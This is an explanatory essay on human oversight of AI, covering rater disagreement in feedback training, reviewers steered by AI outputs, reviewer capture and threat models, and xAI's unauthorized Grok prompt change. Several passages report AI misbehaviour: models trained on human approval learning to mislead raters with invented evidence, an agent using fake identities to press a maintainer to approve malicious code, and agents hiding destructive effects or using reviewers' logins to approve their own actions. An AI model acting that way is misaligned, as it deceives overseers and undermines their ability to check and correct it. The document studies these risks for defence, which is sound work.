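| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |

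The gap between women and men fell from 0.21 to 0.08 when the question was about other people, and the gap between Black and white raters fell by roughly half. So whoever writes a guideline can make groups appear to agree more or less just by changing the question.

Women still gave higher scores than men, by nearly the same margin, after the researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related images, so the difference did not come only from images of women. The raters' comments showed that many judged the user's request as well as the image, despite instructions to focus on the image, and that some interpreted a distorted face as a sign of pain. A developer who saw only the scores might mistake these interpretations for views about safety.

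These group differences are small compared with the differences between individuals. Rastogi and colleagues estimate a 55% chance that a woman would rate an image as more harmful than a man would, where 50% would mean no difference. An auditor therefore shouldn't infer a rater's views from their gender or ethnicity. Xu and Jurgens report that demographic traits do not consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar.

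Even so, small differences can change outcomes. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters from one ethnic group and compared them with panels drawn from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged between 24 and 28 (around 6%) that the other panels would probably have passed. A developer with an unrepresentative pool of raters would not know which images these were.

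Scores show that raters differ, but not why. Asking them why is expensive and may not help, since people often can't explain their own decisions accurately. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, instead infer each rater's unstated rules from their ratings.

The researchers applied the method to the DICES conversations. A language model recorded which features each conversation contained, such as a false claim by the user or a change of subject by the chatbot. For each rater, the researchers fitted a short set of rules that predicted when they would call an answer unsafe. They did the same for labels from safety experts, and looked for rules that the rater followed but the experts did not.

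Some raters misunderstood the task and marked answers as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot had responded well. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts called such answers safe, but the policy was unclear on this point. Ratings also differed between groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials were more likely than older raters to consider the response unsafe.

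Each finding needs a different remedy. Better instructions would help people who misunderstood the task, and a clearer policy would settle cases the current one leaves open, but neither would resolve a difference in values.

The researchers tested the method by prompting a model to act as two raters, one who treated weapons as safe and one who treated drugs as safe. The method recovered both rules. On other datasets, however, the rules it inferred predicted only 71–91% of labels correctly, so an inferred rule is a good reason to examine someone's ratings but doesn't prove why they gave them.

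### Which disagreements to keep

The Bradley-Terry arithmetic is the same whether a bloc of raters is prejudiced or has good reasons for its view. If the 30% who reject an answer are Muslims who recognise an insult that the other raters miss, removing them as outliers would exclude the people who know most about the harm.

Coyne argues that how a developer should treat disagreement among raters depends on the raters' role. If they stand in for the designers, as at OpenAI in 2022, a dissenting rating is an error and the designers can overrule it. If they provide evidence about a fact, the developer should prefer people with relevant knowledge. If the question is what a community finds offensive, the spread of opinion is part of the answer. And if raters have authority because they represent the public, the developer has no right to remove those who disagree with it.

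Problems arise when a developer mixes these roles. A company may remove raters who disagree with its staff and then advertise that the public shaped its model. Coyne warns that the raters would then seem responsible for harm, although the designers had kept most of the control. Green raised a similar worry about officials who sign off on an algorithm's decisions.

Others doubt that the ratings express a view at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people in surveys often answer questions they have no opinion on, then answer differently the next time. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to check whether a rating is stable before debating how to represent it. When the team removed highly inconsistent raters,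 the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. It also makes the filter a policy choice, since removing these raters changes what the model learns to treat as harmful. The filter can't remove prejudice either. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a consistency check will not catch someone who always interprets "helpful" differently from everyone else. A rater who always excuses insults against one group would pass for the same reason.

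Majority voting, a common way to settle disagreements, discards minority views most thoroughly. If seven raters call an answer safe and three call it unsafe, the reward model receives the label "safe", as it would if all ten had agreed. Voting also exaggerates narrow leads. With the 30% bloc, A wins 45% of individual ratings. But if a random panel of five votes on each comparison, A wins only about 41% of the panel decisions, and B's lead in score grows from 0.20 to 0.38.

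Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES had rules that caught unsafe conversations the overall majority had passed. They suggest adding underrepresented groups' rules to the majority's. This would protect people whose objections the majority outvotes, but it can only make a policy stricter, so it would not help in the many cases where Suvarna and colleagues found that outsiders saw harm and group members did not.

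Keeping every rating may also make models safer. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and used them to train several models. Raters disagreed at least slightly about 85% of the answers. Training on all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. Part of that gain may have come from having more examples, because a majority vote reduces several ratings to one.

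The same experiment shows that a developer has to choose whose views to use. Models trained on ratings from women, liberals or white people scored 3 to 5 percentage points better on toxicity or emotional awareness than models trained on ratings from men, conservatives or Black people. But these groups also rated the answers differently. Men, for instance, rated them as 18% less toxic than women did, so whether a model has improved depends partly on whose idea of toxicity the test uses.

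Even a reward model trained on every rating usually gives each answer a single score, so a large group can still outweigh a small one. Coyne describes an alternative called jury learning, which predicts how each rater would judge an answer and lets the developer choose which groups sit on the "jury" and in what proportions. An auditor can then see that choice, though the method doesn't determine who should be on the jury.

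Separating strictness from bias makes part of the dispute easier to resolve. A rater who is lenient about all insults has a different standard, which a developer may want to keep, but a rater who is lenient only about insults to Muslims is biased, because they treat comparable cases differently depending on whom the cases concern. Comparing each rater's judgments across target groups can reveal this difference, but comparing the rater with the majority cannot. People still disagree about which cases are comparable, for example whether a joke about a persecuted minority is as harmful as the same joke about a majority. The developer should answer such questions openly in the guideline, so that people outside the company can challenge the answers.

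### When the rater hands the work to a chatbot

All of this assumes that a person gave the rating. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). Three contractors described the ban on using AI to the site, and two of them said people had been dismissed for breaking it. One admitted breaking the ban and showed what they presented as a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a company that supplied two of the contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

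The sources are anonymous and nobody gives a count, so the scale is unclear. One contractor said there were "tons" of cases in a group of thousands, and an internal document shows that the projects can include more than ten thousand people.

Developers who openly use AI raters know which model they are using and can test it for bias. When a contractor secretly uses a chatbot, the developer doesn't know which model it is and can't test it. If many contractors use the same one, its biases will influence the scores as a bloc of like-minded people would. The usual quality checks may not help, because AI raters tend to disagree with one another less than people do, according to earlier research that Oesterling and colleagues cite. A developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality could therefore favour the contractors who cheat.

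The companies rely on other contractors to catch raters who cheat. These second-level reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and work finished suspiciously fast. They must judge the overall pattern and may not use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable. They also may not tell raters what made them suspicious, because that would make cheating easier to hide.

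Secrecy makes sense for that purpose, but it makes the accusation hard for an innocent contractor to answer. Someone writing in a second language might repeat words for ordinary reasons. Removing contractors changes who is left to rate, so an auditor should check the removals for bias too. Seeded cases could provide firmer evidence of bad rating, though they would not show whether AI was the cause.

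A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. They doubted this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. A single rater would indeed have little effect. If one rater in 500 always chose the worse answer, a 60% preference for the better one would fall only to 59.9%. Random choices could weaken that preference but never reverse it. But if one rater in six deliberately chose the worse answer, the two answers would tie.

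## Checking whether the AI system steers its reviewer

An honest, careful reviewer can still approve a bad output because of how the AI system presents it. This is hard to spot because it looks like agreement. A loan officer who accepts 95% of a credit model's recommendations may have studied every file and found the model usually right, or may have glanced at the score and signed.

To tell these apart, an investigator needs to know what the officer would have decided if the output had been different or absent. Researchers find out by giving people the same case and changing only what they see alongside it.

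### How an output influences its reviewer

The simplest influence is anchoring, in which people who see a number first tend to adjust away from it too little. An officer who reads a risk score of 70 before opening the file will probably end up closer to 70 than one who reads the file first, even if both think poorly of the model. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites earlier work in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation only after deciding for themselves.

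The source of a recommendation can influence a reviewer separately from its content. A reviewer may give a machine's score more or less weight than an identical score from a colleague.

Organisations often provide explanations so that reviewers can find faulty reasoning. But checking an explanation takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people mostly avoid this effort and take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. An explanation could therefore make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

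Flattery matters most for the contractors who rate chatbot answers. Suppose a user submits a weak business plan, and one answer praises it while the other points out that the costs exceed the revenue. A rater who likes a pleasant tone may prefer the praise. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long.

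The hardest influence to resist is control over what the reviewer sees. An engineer who supervises an AI agent may read only the agent's description of a command. If the description leaves out that the command also deletes the backups, the engineer can approve it without making any error in reasoning. Slowing down may help a reviewer who is shown a misleading score, but this engineer needs information from another source, such as a log the agent can't edit.

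### Teachers correcting a machine's marks

An experiment in Greece isolated the effect of the machine label. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 working teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, along with a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. The others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient.

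The researchers told each teacher, at random, either that the 5 came from a colleague or that it came from an AI grading system, and then asked for the teacher's own mark. They measured how far that mark was from the fair one, so a teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off.

| Suggested mark | Average error, colleague's label | Average error, AI label | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
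| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (not significant) |

The study's headline result is that, when the mark was too harsh, the AI label made the remaining error 22% larger than a colleague's label did. This figure is the adjusted difference of 0.30 points divided by the average error under a colleague's label. The adjustment accounts for characteristics such as the teacher's subject, county and age. Without it, the difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%.

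The label made no significant difference for lenient marks, but that estimate is imprecise, and an effect as large as the one for harsh marks would fit the data. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks, so we can't conclude that teachers simply trust AI more than people.

The teachers rated the AI less favourably than a colleague. On average, they were also slightly unwilling to let AI grade, at −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5. An organisation that surveyed their trust in AI would probably not have guessed that they were deferring to it.

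It is less clear why the teachers deferred. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, and they attribute about 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability. But they inconsistently report both that the AI label raised perceived ability for harsh marks and that teachers considered the AI less able than a colleague in both situations. The teachers also answered these questions after choosing a mark, so they may have answered partly to justify their choice.

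The effect was significant among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but not among those who were older, had only a bachelor's degree, taught science or felt less confident. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some of the groups' uncertainty ranges overlap. Still, a school has no reason to assume that the teachers most confident with technology will be its best reviewers.

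The starting number may also have influenced teachers more than the label did. Even when the harsh mark came from a colleague, teachers were still 1.4 points off on average, almost half the original error. Anchoring may explain much of the remaining error, but the experiment had no group without a suggested mark, so some of it could reflect the teachers' own standards.

The teachers already had a list of the mistakes, so it is striking that so much of the error remained. But the experiment can't show how they would handle an ambiguous essay at the end of a long day, or what they would do if a real student's grade depended on their decision.

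### Recruiters choosing between equal candidates

In the teacher experiment, the suggested mark was plainly wrong. Biased advice can have more influence when nothing in the case contradicts it.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people in the United States who were asked to screen job candidates. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that selected him, so every remaining decision selected two men from one group and one from the other.

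Participants first chose without AI. They then saw simulated recommendations that were either balanced or biased to different degrees. These are the results for well-paid, high-status jobs:

| Share of AI recommendations that favoured white candidates | How often participants chose two white candidates |
|---|---|
| No AI | 49% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 74% | 75% |
| 26% | 25% |
| 100% | 90% |
| 0% | 9% |

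With moderate bias, the participants reproduced the AI's preferences almost exactly. They resisted a little only when it recommended one group every time.

Recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre experiment followed their AI much less closely than Wilson and colleagues' participants did. One likely reason is that Wilson and colleagues made the candidates equally good and forced participants to favour one group, so even weak advice could settle the choice. Their participants were also members of the public, and few had much hiring experience. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show that people would accept a clearly worse candidate on an AI's recommendation.

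But real shortlists often contain several people of similar quality, and biased advice could tip those choices without anyone picking a weaker candidate.

When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who called its recommendations poor became about 45 percentage points less likely to choose two white candidates. Neither participants' stated beliefs about race and status nor their scores on an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, helped to predict their choices. An employer could therefore remove every prejudiced recruiter and still get biased hiring decisions if its AI is biased.

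Taking that test before the screening task seemed to make people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for using the test as training.

### Doctors whose AI got worse

A reviewer who has learnt to trust a system may not notice when it breaks. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 48 participants. The paper describes them as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

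The AI system was right 90% of the time in the first ten cases, then 60%, then 50%, and finally never. In the last ten cases, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong at the end, so 58% accuracy means they accepted 42% of its recommendations. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and when the researchers asked directly, only 18 said they had noticed.

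### Judging before seeing the answer

Half of the participants used a safeguard called cognitive forcing, which makes people think at the moment of decision instead of relying on a quick impression. They classified each heart sound themselves before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. The other half saw the AI's answer first.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer didn't help overall. In the last ten cases, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The study is small, and in those cases the AI was always wrong and the sounds and pictures didn't match, so the result is better evidence that the safeguard failed than that it does harm.

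Participants who judged first were about as accurate in their unaided answers at the end as at the beginning, but they became less confident in those answers. They also often gave up a right answer. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

Deferring to an AI can be reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Only the AI is right in 0.96 × 0.20 = 19.2% of cases, and only the doctor is right in 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%. The AI is therefore right in six out of seven disagreements, and the doctor should usually give way. But if the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, the doctor is right in four out of five disagreements, and a doctor who still believes the 96% figure will usually be wrong to give way.

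The number of disagreements could reveal the fault. In this example, the doctor and the AI disagree in about 22% of cases when the AI works properly, in 50% when it is right half the time, and in 80% when it is always wrong. One doctor may blame a run of disagreements on a bad day, but a hospital that records first judgments from many doctors can see whether they all began to disagree with the AI in the same week. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better able than busy doctors to detect malfunctions.

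An earlier study by Buçinca and colleagues had more favourable results. It asked 199 people online to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, ask for the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. These three forms of cognitive forcing reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions, but didn't eliminate it.

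The two studies are less contradictory than they look. The meal experiment's main comparison combines all three methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of judging first. Its participants were also ordinary people choosing food, whereas the doctors in the other study worked with an AI that got worse after they had been told how accurate it was.

Cognitive forcing has drawbacks even when it works. People in the meal experiment gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced their over-reliance the most. The benefits went mainly to people who enjoy mental effort, who may need the least help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites evidence that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

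Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer is still useful to an investigator, because it records their independent opinion. If reviewers often replace a right answer with the AI's wrong one, the AI is steering them, whatever their overall acceptance rate. An organisation could also send disagreements to a second reviewer without revealing which answer came from the AI.

### When training rewards persuasion

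Unlike a label or score that misleads a doctor or teacher, a chatbot trained on human ratings adapts to its raters, because training makes the answers they approve more common. If raters approve confident mistakes, the chatbot can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, even if nobody intended this.

In an early demonstration, Wen and colleagues trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had up to three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. For the questions about passages, people went from accepting 41% of wrong answers to accepting 65% with one reward model, and from 47% to 70% with another.

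The trained models had learnt to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programs they wrote were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for, so a wrong program could still pass a reviewer's simple tests.

Later work cast doubt on how far this applies to normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. In the question-answering task, the reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward a convincing argument but couldn't check it. The model being trained usually received too little of the passage to work out the answer. When Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems in one of the experiments, training made the model more accurate instead.

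They didn't repeat the tests with human judges, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. Wen's team replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it. If so, the experiment is best read as a warning about reviewers who can't check the evidence. A contractor with three minutes and no access to the source may be in that position, but a developer can provide more time and access.

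*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with different tests. After a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80% of its answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. A developer who looked only at satisfaction would have judged the training a success, but in a simulated marketplace, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and statements that were true but misleading.

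AI agents can also pressure a reviewer directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which an agent used fake identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

### Why people trust machines both too much and too little

The same person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, though the two seem like opposites. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right 90% of the time at first, but the participants using it were right only 81% of the time, so they must have rejected some good advice. By the end, they were accepting bad advice.

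Reviewers can appear to show both aversion and automation bias whenever they can't tell good outputs from bad ones. Suppose an AI produces 100 outputs, 90 of them right, and a reviewer accepts 80% of the outputs without being able to tell which are right. On average, the reviewer rejects 18 right outputs, which looks like aversion, and accepts eight of the ten wrong ones, which looks like automation bias.

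*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined more than 160 studies covering over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. People preferred AI when they thought both that it was more capable than a human and that the task didn't call for a personal approach, as in forecasting sales. Otherwise, they preferred a human.

Another review, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), found a mild average aversion to AI among 76,142 participants in consumer research. The aversion varied with the context and with how researchers studied it.

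However, reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to what they do. They can dislike the idea of a machine making a decision and still follow its answer once they see it. The Greek teachers were reluctant to let AI grade, but they corrected its harsh marks less than they corrected a colleague's.

Experts can also give AI predictions too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that this was partly why AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own information. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate clues would be.

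Reviewers' trust in an AI probably also depends on whether they notice its mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw errors, even though the system was performing as well as expected. Reviewers who recognise an error may therefore reject good advice later. In the heart-sound experiment, few participants noticed when the AI went from mostly right to always wrong, and average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0.

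Higher stakes seem to make people more wary of AI. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians, of whom 75% said they would trust AI with stable patients but only 44% with critically ill ones. These are stated attitudes, though, and heavy workloads in intensive care could lead clinicians to rely on AI more in practice.

Warning reviewers that the AI makes mistakes is easy, but the results are mixed. The warning in the Joint Research Centre experiment made no detectable difference to how closely professionals followed the AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that a warning made people less likely to adopt a biased AI's errors. In that experiment, 93% of those warned said they had noticed mistakes, compared with 82% of the others. The participants who accepted the most bad advice also tended to find the AI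 more helpful, so satisfaction with a tool isn't good evidence that people are checking it.

A warning can also make reviewers reject more of everything. If the reviewer who accepted 80% of outputs now accepts 60%, they catch four of the ten wrong outputs instead of two, but they also reject 36 right ones instead of 18. To catch more wrong outputs and reject fewer right ones, they must learn to recognise the errors. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment, similarly says in Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* that training has to show people how and when their judgment is likely to fail.

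## Finding who could capture the role

A reviewer who can recognise every faulty output offers no protection if someone has paid or frightened them into approving faulty ones, or if they have no time to look. Since a captured reviewer's approval looks the same as an honest reviewer's, an auditor should first work out who would gain from controlling the reviewer and how they could do it. Economists and political scientists have asked the same questions about government regulators for more than fifty years, and have found that people often allege capture on thin evidence.

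### Capture in the study of regulation

The usual starting point is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the economist Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can do things for an industry that the industry can't do for itself, such as keeping out competitors. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

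Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, but people have associated the article with the idea ever since.

Stigler also thought that researchers should infer the true purpose of a regulation from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this. Almost every rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. They say that capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

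- Give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to dispute.
- Show that policy moved away from it and towards the special interest.
- Show that the special interest deliberately acted to bring this about, and effectively enough to explain an appreciable part of the change.

Scholars have often skipped the last step by quoting a famous letter as proof of capture. In 1892, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that one interested observer expected capture.

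In another supposedly classic case, the Federal Radio Commission refused in 1927 to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. Later writers blamed existing stations, saying they wanted to shut out rivals. Moss and Carpenter write in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a closer look at the history turned up essentially no evidence of this, and that every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

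Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it completely. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but don't eliminate them. In a simplified form of their formula, if a regulation has benefits B and costs K, and capture causes a loss C, then capture is weak when B − K − C is positive and strong when it is negative. They suspect that strong capture is quite rare, so abolishing a captured regulation would usually do more harm than repairing it.

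The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof exceptionally demanding, because the public interest is so hard to identify. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, the case they consider closest to meeting the standard, is open to question. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases, but they think false diagnoses are far more common.

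### What carries over to a single reviewer

The first part of the test is easier to meet for a reviewer than for a government agency, because a reviewer usually works from a written policy that the auditor can compare decisions with. But an interested party may have shaped the policy too, so the auditor should also check whether the policy protects the people it is meant to protect.

The second part requires enough decisions to show a pattern. The third usually requires evidence from outside the case files, such as messages, payments or instructions from a manager. An auditor with only the files can show that a reviewer's decisions favoured certain customers, against the policy, but not that the customers paid for it. A mistaken accusation of bribery could end the career of someone who had misread the rules.

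Capture through incompetence would fail the third part of the test, since it can happen without anyone intending it. That lack of intent is a good reason not to accuse anyone, but it doesn't help the people the reviewer was supposed to protect.

The distinction between weak and strong capture also applies to a single role. Suppose an honest reviewer keeps out 50 dangerous users a month whom an automatic system would have let back in. A corrupt reviewer who sells access to five of them still keeps out 45, so the role is weakly captured and worth repairing. But if the reviewer also sells access to 60 dangerous users whom the automatic system would have kept out, the role is strongly captured, and the company would be safer without a reviewer.

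### A threat model for human oversight

In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, apply threat modelling to reviewers. They map who is involved and what needs protecting, list possible attacks, choose countermeasures, and then check for gaps.

Their map has six parts: the AI system, its users, the reviewers, the software that reviewers work with, their superiors, and an external advisory board that issues guidelines. Between some of these lie privilege boundaries, where one side has more rights in the system than the other or can intervene in what the other does. There are five:

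- Between users and the AI system, which exchange requests and outputs.
- Between users and reviewers, who receive users' complaints and reports.
- Between the AI system and reviewers, who receive data about its operation and can correct it or shut it down.
- Between reviewers and superiors, who receive reports and give instructions.
- Between reviewers and the advisory board, which sends guidelines.

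At each boundary, an auditor can ask who might send something across that doesn't belong, such as a false complaint, an improper instruction or a guideline written to benefit one company.

The assets to protect include reviewers' login details and any sensitive data about users. Ditz and colleagues add the three traditional goals of computer security (keeping information confidential, correct and available) and the four conditions of effective oversight (causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions). The organisation therefore has to protect reviewers' motives as well as their login details.

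Bribery undermines fitting intentions, because a bribed reviewer still controls what they do but now wants the wrong thing. Coercion undermines self-control, because a threatened reviewer may want to do the job properly while someone else dictates the decision. Rules on gifts and conflicts of interest may deter a reviewer from taking a bribe, but a threatened reviewer needs a safe way to report the threat and someone who can take over the case.

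Ditz and colleagues count stolen login details as an attack on self-control too, since the system records whatever the thief does as the reviewer's own action. This stretches the term, because the reviewer still controls their own actions. But it is a useful warning for auditors, who should confirm that the named reviewer made a decision before judging the reviewer by it. The thief could also be an AI agent, which could use the reviewer's login to approve its own actions.

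Other attacks don't change the reviewer's motives. Tampering with the AI's training data makes the reviewer's knowledge of the system out of date, and knocking the reviewer's network offline prevents them from intervening. A reviewer who can edit the activity logs can hide what they did under bribery or threat, so reviewers should not be able to change the records of their own decisions.

The paper's worked example is an eye clinic where doctors check the diagnoses an AI suggests from retinal scans. The doctor's computer is often in the consulting room, where patients may be left alone with it because of staff shortages. An attacker could therefore reach it by booking an appointment, a risk the clinic would overlook if it thought only about remote hackers.

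Ditz and colleagues describe their list as a minimum and leave each organisation to rank the threats by how easy they are to carry out and how much damage they are likely to do. They also call for research on how well the countermeasures work for human oversight. A bigger gap is that the model includes superiors as a way into the system, but none of the attacks it works through involves a manager who misuses real authority.

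### Deciding who keeps access to a chatbot

Consider a company whose software suspends chatbot accounts that seem to break its rules, for instance by producing messages for a scam. A reviewer reads the flagged conversations and either restores the account or closes it for good. A threat model for this job might begin like this:

| Who might interfere | Possible motive | Useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|
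| A suspended user, or a middleman who sells reinstatements | Getting the account back | Random assignment of cases, and a second reviewer for serious ones |
| A user's rival or harasser | Getting someone else's account closed | Checking complaints against the conversations, and a right of appeal |
| A criminal group | Obtaining private conversations | Showing reviewers only what they need, and logging every file they open |
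| A sales manager | Keeping a large customer | A separate chain of command, and written instructions |
| Someone who helps write the rules | An exception for their own organisation | Disclosure of interests, and outside comment on the rules |
| An AI agent with access to company systems | Finishing a task that a suspension would interrupt | Keeping reviewers' logins out of the agent's reach |

Only some of these people want the reviewer to be lenient. An auditor who examined only restored accounts would miss a reviewer who closed an innocent user's account as a favour to that user's rival.

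Random assignment makes a bribe less valuable, because the buyer can't be sure of reaching a bribed reviewer. Suppose a middleman has bribed two of a company's 20 reviewers. An appeal assigned at random has a 10% chance of reaching one of them. If two randomly assigned reviewers must agree to restore an account, both will be corrupt in one case in 190, or about 0.5%.

But a suspended user may be able to appeal again. If one reviewer decides each appeal, the chance of reaching a corrupt reviewer at least once in ten appeals is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If two reviewers decide each appeal, the chance that both are corrupt at least once is about 5%. The company therefore needs to limit repeat appeals or let later reviewers see the earlier refusals.

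Using two reviewers also doubles the work and makes innocent users wait longer. A company could require a second opinion only when the original flag was serious and for a random sample of the rest, so that nobody knows which decisions a colleague will see.

### Going around the reviewer

An attacker may not need to capture a reviewer if they can avoid the review. Something like this happened in May 2025 at xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot. For several hours, Grok answered unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that courts, journalists and human rights groups have widely disputed. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025).

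xAI's statement, which VentureBeat published in full, blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives with every request. Someone had changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May so that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that this violated its policies and that the change had circumvented its process for reviewing prompts.

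xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to ensure that employees couldn't alter the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to respond at any hour to bad answers that automatic systems missed.

But the statement did not identify who made the change, what exactly they wrote or how they got past the review, and VentureBeat found the motive unclear. The claim that a "rogue employee" was responsible came from Grok's replies to users, and so did a supposed copy of the altered prompt. Neither is good evidence, since a chatbot can make up its answers.

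By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the incident suggests capture but does not prove it. The answers plainly departed from xAI's own policies, which serve as the benchmark, but the public facts don't establish who intended what. They are consistent with a politically motivated employee, a failed experiment or an instruction from someone senior.

A similar incident had also happened in February 2025, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. So xAI already had reason to know that one person could alter the prompt without approval.

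Publishing the prompts lets outsiders notice some changes, but a company can influence a chatbot in other ways. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from that April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training could have caused the difference. An xAI engineer replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about these other controls too.

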